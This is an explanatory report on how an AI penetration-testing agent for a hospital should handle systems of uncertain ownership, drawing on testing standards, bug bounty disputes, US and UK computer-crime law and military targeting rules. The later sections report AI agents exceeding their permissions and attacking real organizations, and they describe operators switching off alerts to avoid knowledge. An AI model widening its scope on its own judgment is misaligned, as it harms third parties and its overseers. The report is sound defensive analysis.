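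### A partner's network

Two organizations usually share responsibility for a VPN between them. Alder owns and administers the equipment at its end, and the laboratory owns and administers the equipment at the other end, along with the machines behind it. Those machines hold test results for Alder's patients and probably for patients of other hospitals.

Alder's interest in its patients' results doesn't give it control of the machines that store them. The laboratory may have agreed to send Alder the results, or even to let Alder's doctors look them up, but neither agreement would let Alder's testers break into the database.

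Alder can consent to tests of its VPN equipment, the hospital servers that can reach the tunnel, and the firewall rules that control what traffic may pass. The laboratory must consent to tests of anything beyond its end of the tunnel. If an outside company hosts the laboratory's machines, that company's rules apply too.

For asset D, the hospital server and Alder's VPN equipment are in scope, provided their addresses are on the list. The laboratory's machines are out of scope. Because of address translation, the agent can't rely on addresses to find the boundary. It should treat anything it can reach only through the tunnel as the laboratory's, unless Alder's records show otherwise.

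The agent can still learn a lot without sending anything through the tunnel. Alder's firewall settings list the laboratory addresses that hospital servers may contact and the kinds of traffic allowed. If the hospital needs to reach only one results server but its firewall lets any hospital computer reach the laboratory's whole network, that is a serious flaw, and Alder can correct it on its own equipment.

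### A connected software service

The payroll company owns or rents the equipment behind its service and runs the software. Alder administers its own account, which includes choosing the users and issuing and canceling tokens. The account holds records about Alder's staff, and the same service holds other employers' records.

Alder can review the account's settings or cancel the token without asking anyone. It can probably let a tester sign in as an ordinary user, if the payroll company's terms allow that. Any attempt to break into the service needs the consent of the payroll company, which may have to follow its own cloud provider's rules.

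Attackers have used tokens like Alder's to commit some very large thefts. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft, whose product Drift is a chat program that companies put on their websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores sales and customer support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, dated the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the tokens on August 20.

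In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst said the company knew of more than 700 organizations that the thefts might have affected. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both could be accurate, because 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers and Google counted organizations that were only potentially affected. Another Google analyst said a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

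Larsen and colleagues later found that, beyond the damage to Salesforce records, the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the program as compromised.

Many of the records concerned people who had no dealings with Drift. The tax software company Avalara was one of the affected customers. Its *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift* says the attackers could search records including business contacts, support cases and billing entries. Avalara encouraged its own customers to check whether they had ever put passwords in a support case. Those customers had entrusted their information to Avalara, which had connected its records to Drift.

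The effects lasted well after the tokens were cancelled. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reports that the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach in January 2026 and that the attackers were using data from the Drift thefts. Cory Michal, a security executive at AppOmni, said the attackers appeared to have found other passwords and tokens in the stolen records. Those would keep working until each customer replaced them.

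A similar theft followed in June 2026 through Klue, a service that collects information about a company's competitors. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), it started with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned, but which the system still accepted. The attackers then stole tokens that customers had given Klue for services including Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity companies had confirmed that the breach affected them.

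Alder's token works in the opposite direction, because the hospital holds it and it opens an account at the outside service. The agent is again unsure how much access it gives. The token might only allow someone to read Alder's payroll totals, or it might let them change the bank account that receives a nurse's salary. The agent often can't tell which by looking at the token, and using it to find out would mean entering the payroll service.

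Asset E therefore gets two verdicts. The settings file is in scope, and the agent should report that anyone who breaks into the server can read the token. The payroll service, including Alder's account there, is out of scope because the current rules of engagement list only Alder's addresses and names. Alder's payroll administrator can check the token's permissions in the account settings and cancel the token the same day. If Alder wants the agent to sign in to the account, Alder can amend the scope after checking the payroll company's terms.

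### Does leaving out third parties make a test unrealistic?

The attacks through VSA, Drift and Klue are also the best argument against these verdicts. Real attackers use service providers and connected software because one break-in can give them hundreds of victims. An attacker who found the same password as Alder's agent would use it. If the agent stops at each of these boundaries, the hospital may get a favorable report while the provider's console remains the easiest way in.

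This is a good reason for Alder to negotiate a wider scope before the test. It doesn't give an agent authority to widen the scope during the test, because the provider and its other clients still have the right to refuse, even if a wider test would be more informative. Tests also leave out other things that attackers do, such as locking a hospital's files and demanding a ransom.

A test with joint consent comes closest to a real attack. Alder, its service provider and the testers could agree on one set of rules that names the console, limits the agent to Alder's machines and gives a contact at each organization. The provider's staff could then find out whether they would notice an intruder. But the provider might refuse, or take months to consult its other clients, and a small hospital may have little power to insist.

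A large customer can demand that its suppliers arrange their own tests. Google's *Penetration Testing Guidelines* ask suppliers to have an outside firm test all the infrastructure they use to serve Google, plus any other system that infrastructure depends on for security. The test must be from the past 12 months. Alder could put a similar requirement in its contracts. It would learn more about the provider's defenses, but the provider's testers would have no reason to search Alder's server, which held the console password.

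Testers can also simulate the other organization. Microsoft encourages testers to create trial tenants so they can try to cross between tenants without touching a real customer's data. Alder's service provider could add a fictitious 41st client to the console, with a few worthless machines, and let the agent try to reach it from Alder's account. The provider would still have to consent, since the agent would be attacking its console, but the 39 other real clients would face much less risk. If the provider refused, Alder could build a copy of the console on its own equipment. But the copy might have different settings from the original, so a failed attack on it would be weak evidence that the real console was safe.

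The same is true of the laboratory. Alder could put a dummy results server on its own network and see whether an intruder on a hospital computer could reach it and whether the hospital's staff would notice. This would test Alder's defenses well, but it wouldn't test the laboratory's.

When the agent finds a route nobody planned for, it has to stop at the boundary and report the route, much as human testers are expected to stop and ask. The rail equipment maker Wabtec has a similar rule for people who look for flaws in its products. Its *Product Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reporting* bars tests of third-party services and requires anyone who gains access to a system or account to stop there and not explore what else they could reach.

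If the agent stops, the last step of the attack remains unproven, and a client may be slow to act on a warning about what an attacker might do. But someone with the right to take that step can often take it for the agent. The service provider can check within minutes whether the password from Alder's server still works and which clients' machines it gives control of. The laboratory can check which of its systems accept connections from the hospital.

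## What do human testers do when they find an unlisted system?

Human testers should leave an unlisted system alone until the client adds it to the scope in writing. The main handbooks broadly agree, though they differ on who decides whether the system is in scope. They give more advice on preventing such surprises than on handling them.

### Questions before the test

PTES includes a questionnaire for the client's system administrators. One question is whether the network contains systems that the client doesn't own and that may need extra approval. PTES also tells testers to settle whether the scope includes the firewalls between them and the target, and which outside providers it covers.

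These questions would have helped Alder. An administrator would probably have mentioned the service provider and the laboratory, since the hospital works with both, and the rules of engagement could then have covered the console and the VPN. But the administrator might have forgotten the payroll token, and might not have known that someone else was using one of Alder's old addresses. People answering a questionnaire can list only the connections they remember, so the systems testers find will often be ones nobody at the client had in mind.

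Guidance differs on who should get permission from outside companies. The *Penetration testing welcome pack*, a handbook for clients of the testing firm Volkis, asks the client to get it. PTES gives testers more of the responsibility and warns that they will have to answer for any laws they break. The client is usually better placed to ask because it already has a contract with the provider. But testers who accept the client's word can't tell whether the provider agreed, so they have good reason to ask for a copy of the consent.

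PTES also recommends an emergency contact list with two technical contacts at the client and two at each target organization, which may be a different company. There should be two ways to reach each person at any hour. Testers and the client hold a short meeting every day about plans, progress and problems. A tester who finds an unlisted system can phone a contact if the question is urgent, or raise it at the next meeting.

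### A system that turns up midway

Under PTES, any addition to the scope is new work. The testers describe it in a statement of work and don't start until both sides have signed.

This rule protects the testers' income as well as their legal position. PTES gives the example of a customer who pays $100,000 for tests of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. A firm working at that rate would lose money by testing a 101st address for free, so its testers have a commercial reason to test only the listed addresses. An AI agent can often test one more address for almost nothing, which removes that reason.

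According to Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-115*, a summary of the NIST guide, testers who find new targets during an attack may return to the discovery stage, in which they identify and examine systems. Their findings may also lead to more planning to expand the scope. If the new machine is inside Alder's authorized range and clearly belongs to Alder, the testers can go straight back to discovery. If it is outside the range, they need to return to planning first, because only the client can add the machine to the scope. An agent that alternated between discovery and attack would skip planning and treat every new machine as a target.

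The PCI Security Standards Council sets security rules for organizations that handle payment cards. Its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) notes that a test may take longer if the testers "uncover additional scope". The guidance also says that if testers break into the cardholder data environment, meaning the people, processes and technology that handle card data, the scope may allow them to continue and attack other systems in that environment.

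The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) left this choice to the tester, who "may elect to continue exploring". The 2017 wording leaves it to whoever writes the scope. The practical difference may be small, since the 2015 edition also required testers to follow the rules of engagement.

The council uses "scope" in a second sense that could mislead an agent. A system can be in scope for the card security rules because a break-in there could expose card data, whether or not anyone has permission to attack it. Testers check that networks supposedly cut off from card data really are. If such a network can reach the data, the organization must either block the connection or have that network fully tested.

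Suppose Alder's cafeteria takes card payments, and a tester finds that the partner laboratory's network can reach the tills. The laboratory's network now matters for Alder's card security, but Alder still can't authorize an attack on it.

The council's guidance is clearer about asset C, the service provider's console. If an outside company provides a web portal for managing the client's infrastructure, testers should leave the portal out of the test unless the scope includes it. The provider has to arrange its own tests and give customers evidence of them. This rule covers portals that customers use themselves, so the case for leaving out a console that serves 40 clients is even stronger.

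In a red-team exercise, a tester who phoned the IT department with a question would give the exercise away. Under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for simulated attacks on financial institutions, a small control team inside the institution manages the test without the defenders knowing about it. Testers can take their doubts to the control team instead.

When the written scope doesn't settle a case, *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* suggests asking whether the client is responsible for fixing the flaw. This works well for asset A, since Alder fixes its portal and the hosting company fixes the web server underneath. It works less well for the scanner archive in the earlier hospital example, where a contractor installs the fixes but the hospital can authorize the test. The note describes its method as unsatisfying and quotes the tester Jake Williams,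 who says the way to settle the question is to talk to the customer. Williams also says his team reports every issue it finds, even outside the scope.

An unlisted system can be a useful finding even if nobody breaks into it. *Security Assessment* lists a search for "undeclared hosts/networks" among the tasks in a California state testing program. Testers compare what they can see from outside with what the organization has documented. If Alder has forgotten that a server exists, its staff probably aren't installing security updates on it, and the hospital would want to know that.

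### Strangers who work from a public list

In a bug bounty program, a company invites outside researchers to look for flaws in its systems and pays for useful reports. The researchers usually know only what the company has published about which systems they may test and how. They don't attend daily meetings, and they may have nobody to phone.

Some programs use a wildcard scope, such as `*.alder.example`. A researcher who finds a forgotten server with a matching name can test it without asking, which helps the company because forgotten servers often have old flaws. But a matching name can also lead to an outside service or a stranger's site.

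Other programs define scope by ownership, such as "all systems that Alder owns or controls". This covers a forgotten server whatever its name and excludes someone else's site even if its name matches. However, the researcher has to work out who owns each system, often from outside the organization and with little evidence.

Meta defines the scope of its bug bounty program by ownership and by lists of examples. The program excludes sites that Meta doesn't own or control, with some exceptions for connected services. Researchers may test `fb.com` but not `investor.fb.com`. For WhatsApp, Meta lists several eligible subdomains, including `blog.whatsapp.com`, and two ineligible ones, `alpha.whatsapp.com` and `media.whatsapp.com`. Because Meta calls these lists examples, a subdomain on neither list could be in or out of scope, and Meta tells researchers who are unsure to ask.

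Meta accepts some reports about outside apps and websites that connect to its services, but doesn't give permission to test them. Researchers can report a flaw if they noticed it while watching the data sent to and from their own device, without altering any request, or if they found it with the outside company's permission. In either case, the flaw must be one that could affect Meta's systems or its users' data, such as by exposing an access token.

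Researchers send Meta questions through the same form as reports, and Meta warns that the volume of reports may delay its replies. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the program received nearly 10,000 reports that year, or about 27 a day, and paid for nearly 600. Meta therefore has to handle questions about scope alongside many reports that earn no bounty. A client that has hired a penetration tester has more reason to answer promptly, because it is paying for the tester's time.

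### The Instagram dispute

In 2015, security researcher Wesley Wineberg had a dispute with Facebook over how far his testing could go once he had found a flaw in one of Instagram's servers. A friend had pointed him to the server, `sensu.instagram.com`, which ran on equipment rented from Amazon. On October 21, Wineberg reported the flaw, which let him run commands on the server.

Wineberg used the flaw to read a file containing a database password, then opened the database and found about 60 employee accounts. The passwords were scrambled, but he recovered 12 weak ones, including "changeme" and "password". He reported the accounts a day after the first flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Facebook, Researcher Quarrel Over Instagram Hack*, Wineberg said he asked Facebook whether he should try to move further into its internal network, and that Facebook put the server behind a firewall and didn't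 reply.

According to Threatpost, Facebook told Wineberg on October 28 that his report on the accounts was outside the program's scope. He said Facebook gave no reason. The company later paid $2,500 for the first flaw.

Wineberg had also found a pair of Amazon keys in a settings file on the server. With them he could list 82 storage areas, known as buckets, but open only one. That bucket held a second pair of keys, which opened all 82. He downloaded several buckets, and their contents included source code, images that users had uploaded and the private keys that Instagram used to prove its identity to browsers. He reported this on December 1.

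The same day, Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, phoned the head of Synack, a security company where Wineberg worked as a contractor. Wineberg said Stamos mentioned that lawyers and the police might get involved. Stamos denied threatening legal action and said he had wanted to keep lawyers out of it. Stamos had believed that Wineberg was working for Synack at the time, but Synack said Wineberg had done the research on his own.

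Wineberg said he had followed the program's terms closely and had asked for clarification but received none. Under the policy SecurityWeek quotes, Facebook would not sue researchers or report them to the police if they gave the company time to respond and made "a good faith effort to avoid privacy violations". The quoted passage doesn't mention passwords or keys that researchers find during testing.

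Facebook accused Wineberg of deliberately withholding flaws and going far beyond its guidelines. Stamos objected to the "unnecessary pivot into S3", Amazon's storage service, and to the amount of data Wineberg had downloaded. According to Sophos' *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found Instagram's Million Dollar Bug* (2015), Stamos held that Wineberg broke the rules with the second and third issues, the employee accounts and the storage. eWeek reports that Stamos also called it "expected behavior" that the keys opened the storage, so he didn't regard this as a flaw in itself.

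Wineberg and Facebook agreed that the first flaw was real and worth a reward, and neither disputed that the buckets held Instagram's data. They disagreed about whether permission to look for a flaw included permission to use the credentials it exposed. Facebook had rejected the later findings citing user privacy, but its public statement said that Wineberg had taken "private, non-user data", and Stamos said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. So user privacy doesn't fully explain the company's objection.

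Wineberg's best argument is that he asked and got no answer. Stamos partly accepted this, saying that Facebook hadn't assessed the reports quickly enough and would look at making its policies more explicit. But neither Facebook's silence nor its blocking of access to the server gave him permission to continue. Neither SecurityWeek nor Threatpost reports when Wineberg used the Amazon keys, so it isn't clear whether he had already received the October 28 warning, which would make his case much weaker.

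Facebook also had a good argument about the downloads. Once Wineberg could list a bucket's contents with the second pair of keys, he could have shown how serious the problem was without copying files. PTES recommends this kind of restraint with sensitive data, such as taking a screenshot of a database's structure or a file's permissions to prove access.

Meta's current rules would settle most of the dispute in Facebook's favor. Meta's *Terms & conditions* forbid researchers to exploit a flaw to demonstrate "additional risk", such as the risk that it could expose sensitive company data. Anyone who accesses such data by accident must stop, tell Meta what they saw and delete it. These rules would have let Wineberg report the keys but not try them.

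Researchers may worry that stopping early will earn them less, since Meta bases rewards partly on impact. To address this, Meta says it may pay more if a report leads its own staff to a more serious flaw. A company that deploys a testing agent could similarly give the agent as much credit for reporting a key without using it as for breaking in with it.

### Can an agent work the same way?

An agent can follow many of these rules unchanged. It can leave an unlisted system alone, report it and wait for a written amendment. Waiting may also be less of a problem for an agent than for a human tester, because the agent can work on other authorized systems in the meantime.

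The harder problem is the number of questions. Suppose Alder's authorizing contact needs ten minutes for each unlisted system. A human tester who finds three in a day takes up half an hour of the contact's time. An agent that finds 200 in an hour would create more than 33 hours of work.

The agent can reduce this by grouping its questions. If 150 of the 200 systems are behind the laboratory's VPN, one question might cover all 150. But grouping makes mistakes more serious. If the agent assumes that all 150 machines have the same owner and one belongs to another hospital, a single approval could lead it into the wrong organization.

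An agent's speed also makes PTES's daily meeting less useful. The PCI Security Standards Council calls penetration testing "essentially a manual endeavor" and says a test can last days or weeks. At that pace, a client may hear about a doubtful system before the tester has gone far into it. A fast agent could break into the system and move on to several others before the next meeting, so it needs to stop as soon as it doubts that a system is in scope.

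Alder also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody replies. A human tester might phone a second contact or raise the issue at the next meeting. An agent without instructions for this case might take silence as permission, or abandon the whole test over one system. The safer instruction is to leave that system alone and continue testing the rest.

It is hard to judge how an agent compares with human testers without knowing how often humans break into the wrong organization's systems. PTES warns of the danger but gives no rate. In the university study by Lin and colleagues, the researchers observed no out-of-scope activity by any of the ten professionals, but a group that small can't rule out a fairly high rate. If a quarter of all testers strayed during such a test, a random group of ten would still all stay within scope about 6% of the time (0.75^10). The live supervision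 probably also made the testers more careful than usual.

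## How does the law treat an honest mistake about scope?

A signed contract can make a penetration test legal, but only on systems that the client has the power to open to testers. A tester who breaks into someone else's system by mistake may have broken the law. In the UK, that depends mainly on what the tester knew. In the US, the Supreme Court has not decided how far an honest belief that the access was authorized excuses the tester.

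### What the two laws forbid

The main US law against intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). As published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to anyone who obtains information from a computer after they "intentionally" access it without authorization or go beyond the access they have. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. A first offense can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the motive was private financial gain. Penetration testers work for money, so a prosecutor might argue for the longer term.

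The CFAA doesn't define "authorization" or specify who can give it. It is also open to argument which parts of the offense the word "intentionally" applies to. Suppose a tester breaks into a bakery's server, believing it is Alder's. The tester meant to enter a computer, and if the prosecution has to prove only that, the mistake is no defense. But the tester is innocent if the prosecution must also prove that the tester meant to enter without authorization.

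Other parts of the act cover damage, which includes any impairment of data or of a system's availability. Someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization can be guilty even if they cause the damage by accident. Reckless damage can bring up to five years in prison if it affects medical care or at least ten computers in a year. A careless command on asset C, the service provider's console, could easily affect both.

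Victims can also sue, for example if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Losses include the cost of responding to the intrusion and checking for damage, so the bakery might reach that amount by hiring investigators for a few days, even if the tester changed nothing. The bakery would still have to show that the tester violated the act.

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* deals with mistakes more directly. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by making a computer do something in order to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person "knows at the time" that it is. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that recklessness is not enough. The offense carries a maximum sentence of two years.

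A tester who meant to access a different machine can still be guilty under section 1, because the offense doesn't require intent to access any particular computer. The mistake matters only as evidence that the tester didn't know the access was unauthorized. Section 3, on acts that impair a computer, also requires knowledge that the act is unauthorized, but a person who has that knowledge can be guilty if they were merely reckless about the impairment. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 14 for acts that cause or risk serious damage, such as disruption of health services.

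Under the UK act, access is unauthorized unless the person is entitled to control "access of the kind in question" or has consent from someone who is. Permission for Alder's doctors to look up results in the partner laboratory's database (asset D) therefore wouldn't cover an intrusion. However, a tester who sincerely believed that Alder could authorize the intrusion would lack the knowledge that section 1 requires.

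A mistake can also bring a tester under a foreign law. According to the CPS, a target in England and Wales can be enough of a link for the UK act to apply. If a cloud provider reassigned Alder's old address to a company in Manchester, an American tester who broke into the system there could be subject to British law.

The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized work by US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, though operations abroad also raise questions of international law. It has no such exemption for private testers, and section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act has no exception for good-faith testing.

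The wording of the main offenses had not changed by mid-2026. PolicyRisk's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an unofficial copy of the US Code from May, has the same text on unauthorized access. The UK government's online copy of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* showed no outstanding changes to section 1 in August. Neither copy would show a proposal still before Congress or Parliament.

### Van Buren and the closed gate

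The leading interpretation of the CFAA is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for a man who had offered him about $5,000. The offer was an FBI sting. Department policy allowed searches only for police work, so a jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding his authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

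The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as a forbidden folder. Someone entitled to open the folder doesn't commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason. The Court called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it.

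Van Buren v. United States gives little help to a tester who enters the wrong company's system. Van Buren had permission to use the database, whereas that company never gave the tester permission to use anything. The tester's good motive presumably doesn't authorize the access either, since Van Buren's bad motive didn't make his access unauthorized.

The decision leaves more doubt about systems that do belong to the client. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. Suppose Alder has a scan archive that needs no password, and the rules of engagement exclude it. A tester who opened the archive would break the contract, but whether they would also commit a federal crime could depend on how courts answer that question.

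A legal standard based only on technical barriers would fit penetration testing badly. Testers routinely get past passwords, which that standard would treat as unauthorized access, and only the client's written permission makes this lawful. A court would have to read the contract to tell an authorized test from a crime.

Commentators haven't settled the matter either. A commentary in Lawfare points to another footnote that seems to make authentication (checking who a user is, usually with a password) central, but its author found the Court's answer less clear than he had hoped. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes "lingering uncertainty" about whether a website's terms or a letter telling someone to stay away can close a gate. Its author expects a narrow reading of the gate metaphor, but a tester could not rely on that prediction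 as a rule.

The Court also had no need to decide how the CFAA treats an honest mistake, because Van Buren knew that he was breaking department policy. Justice Thomas wrote in his dissent that the act "might not apply if a person believes he is allowed" to use a computer in a certain way, for instance because such use is common and tolerated. But a dissent doesn't bind other courts, and Thomas was writing about people who exceed the access they have, not testers who enter a stranger's machine.

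### The Justice Department's charging policy

Prosecutors can decline to bring a case that the law would allow. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to improve the security of that class of device or service, or the safety of its users. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge.

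*DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes penetration testers among the people the policy helps. A tester who entered the bakery's server by mistake, stopped at once and told the bakery would have a strong claim to good faith. The claim would be weaker if the tester had first copied the bakery's files to make the client's report more impressive.

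The policy guides prosecutors but doesn't change the law, and the department could replace it, as it did its 2014 policy. The announcement is now in the department's archive, under a notice that the information may be outdated. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the bakery from suing.

### The Iowa courthouse case

In 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, two testers at the security company Coalfire, faced state charges in Iowa after they entered a building that their client had told them to enter. The client was the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts and had hired Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the client authorized physical tests at five locations and specifically requested covert entry after hours.

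One night the two men found an unlocked door at the Dallas County Courthouse. They closed it, got past the lock to document the weakness, and set off an alarm. They say that six deputies and officers came, verified their authorization and told them they were free to go. After Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, the testers went to jail. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorize such a test.

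The testers faced felony burglary charges and, by their account, up to seven years in prison. A month later the charges were reduced to misdemeanor trespass, according to Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped*. KHAK's *Charges Dropped in Iowa Courthouse Break-ins* later reported the dismissal of the Dallas County case, which it attributed to "a simple miscommunication".

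DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff. They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, by their lawyer, Diaz (2026). Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. He says the Judicial Branch did its best to distance itself from the testers after the arrest, and that it couldn't be held to account in court because the legislature had granted it immunity.

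Diaz reports that the settlement provided a payment in return for a release and the end of the lawsuit. Those terms include no ruling on whether the state's courts could authorize a break-in at a county building, so that question is still open. The testers nevertheless say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized.

DeMercurio and Wynn entered a courthouse that was correctly included on their target list, but the list didn't establish whether the client had the power to permit the entry or whether a county official would accept that it did. A client can just as easily sign an authorization for a computer system it doesn't control, and police will find the tester at the scene, not the client.

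The obvious precaution would have been to get the county's consent, but Diaz says the client wanted to keep the test secret from law enforcement so that the results would be realistic. The testers could have sought written consent from a senior county official who would keep the secret, as a control team does in a red-team exercise at a bank.

### Three versions of the same mistake

The two laws lead to different results depending on how the tester came to be in the wrong system. The mistake is easiest to excuse when a listed address has changed hands. Suppose a human tester breaks into asset B, the machine with the unfamiliar login page, and the bakery turns out to have held the address for a month. Under UK law the access was unauthorized, because Alder wasn't entitled to permit it, but the tester committed no section 1 offense if they believed it was authorized. Alder's signed list is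 good evidence of that belief. The login page is evidence against it, though a tester can have reason to doubt their authorization without knowing they lack it.

In the US, the result would depend on whether "intentionally" applies only to the access or also to the lack of authorization. The charging policy makes a federal prosecution unlikely if the tester took care and stopped promptly. The bakery could still try to recover its costs.

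Breaking into an unlisted system is harder to excuse, even if it looks like the client's. Suppose the tester breaks into `alderhealth.example`, which belongs to an unrelated chain of clinics. If the rules of engagement permit tests of listed systems only, it hardly helps that the tester thought the site was Alder's, because they knew they lacked permission either way. But if the rules cover "all systems that Alder owns", a tester who thinks Alder owns the site also thinks they have permission. That belief, if sincere, would be a defense to the section 1 offense.

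Vague rules also favor the tester. The CPS guidance describes the case of Allison, in which an employee looked up customer accounts she knew she wasn't authorized to access. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, said an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority. A court might reason similarly about a contractor whose rules of engagement, like Alder's, don't cover unlisted systems. But the comparison is weaker if the system belongs to the clinics, which gave the tester no authority.

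A tester who carries on after doubt arises faces the most legal risk. The UK offense depends on what the tester knew at the time of each action, so an intrusion can begin innocently and become a crime a few commands later. A tester who finds the bakery's payroll and keeps reading can no longer claim to believe the server is Alder's. Suspicion alone is not enough under section 1, but a prosecutor could argue that a tester who deliberately avoided checking already knew the server was out of scope.

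In the US, a tester who continues after learning that the system is out of scope can't rely on the mistake under either reading of "intentionally". From then on, even accidental damage could lead to a further charge. Any protection from the charging policy would also be weaker, since it depends on the tester's good faith.

### When software chose the target

The UK offense requires that a person know the access is unauthorized. A human tester who chooses a target knows what they chose, but when an AI agent chooses, the person who started it may be unaware of the choice. The CFAA's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and government bodies but doesn't mention software. Neither Van Buren nor the UK cases on unauthorized access in the CPS guidance involved a program that picked its own targets, so how these laws apply to one is open to argument.

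Connecting the operator to the act is fairly easy. Section 1 covers someone who "causes a computer to perform any function", and launching an agent appears to meet that description. It is harder to show that the operator knew the access was unauthorized. Suppose the agent logs at 3 a.m. that a server belongs to a bakery, then breaks in, and the operator doesn't read the log until nine. On a literal reading, no person knew at the time that the access was unauthorized, so nobody committed the offense. A human tester who reached the same conclusion and still broke in could be guilty.

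A prosecutor might reply that a company shouldn't be able to avoid liability by letting software make its decisions, and that the log should count as the company's knowledge. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but it is harder to apply to an offense that depends on what a person knew at a particular moment.

The CPS guidance includes a case, Bignell, in which one person used the computer and others had the relevant knowledge. Two police officers asked a computer operator to look up records for their private use, and he didn't know why they wanted them. The court found that the officers had not committed the section 1 offense. The House of Lords later agreed with the result, reasoning that the officers might merely have made a request and that the computer operator had stayed within his authority. The case offers an agent's operator less protection than it first seems to,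 because the computer operator had permission to use the database, while nobody had given the agent permission to enter the bakery's server.

An Alder administrator might list an address despite knowing that the hospital had given it up, while the tester honestly believes the hospital still holds it. For the offense of impairing a computer, the UK act treats causing an act as equivalent to doing it. If the test crashed the bakery's server, the administrator might therefore face more legal risk than the tester.

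The vendor that sells the agent and the developer that trained its model are less directly involved in the break-in. They may well know that agents sometimes go outside their scope, but that doesn't mean they know this one is inside the bakery's server. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, advice from a company that sells testing agents, cites an April 2026 survey in which 53% of organizations said AI agents exceeded their intended permissions at least occasionally. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that agents in its own tests had attacked real organizations.

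Vendors and developers could be charged with a different UK offense if they supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. The CPS says suspicion is not enough, and tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses and is sold through legitimate channels. Both factors would usually favor the supplier of an agent sold for authorized tests.

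XBOW recommends that contracts define who is responsible for the agent's behavior and who pays for out-of-scope activity. Such a contract can determine whether Alder or the vendor pays for a claim, but not who committed a crime. It also doesn't limit the rights of the bakery, which never signed it.

The literal reading of the UK act also gives operators a perverse incentive to switch off alerts. An operator who gets an alert naming the bakery and lets the agent continue has the knowledge that section 1 requires, while one who switched off the alerts may not. But an operator who did that would have trouble persuading US prosecutors that the test was "designed to avoid any harm".

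## How do armed forces and police treat systems of uncertain identity?

Military operators act on orders, within the limits of international law, and police usually need a judge's approval. Neither has a client to tell them which machines belong on a target list, and both can be unsure whose computer they have reached, as Alder's agent was with asset B.

### Verifying a military target

The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would give a definite military advantage at the time. Because use counts, a company's server can become a military objective when an army starts sending orders through it. It can stop being one when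 the army moves its traffic elsewhere.

Article 57, which Queguiner describes in an article on the International Committee of the Red Cross website, requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. They must use whatever information they can practically get, but they don't have to be certain. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

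Article 52 also has a rule about doubt, but it covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether such an object is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. The rule therefore applies when operators know that a server belongs to a hospital but suspect that an armed group is using it. If they can't tell whether an address leads to a hospital or a barracks, they have to rely mostly on the duty to verify. A server that someone rented anonymously last week is harder still to classify, since nobody can say what it is normally dedicated to.

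The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia addressed doubt about targets in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. In the passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the judges held that an object normally used for civilian purposes must not be attacked unless the information available to the attacker makes it reasonable to believe that the object is serving a military use. This test is stricter than the UK's main computer-crime offense, which depends on what a person actually knew. A commander who sincerely but carelessly mistook a hospital's server for a military one would fail the tribunal's test.

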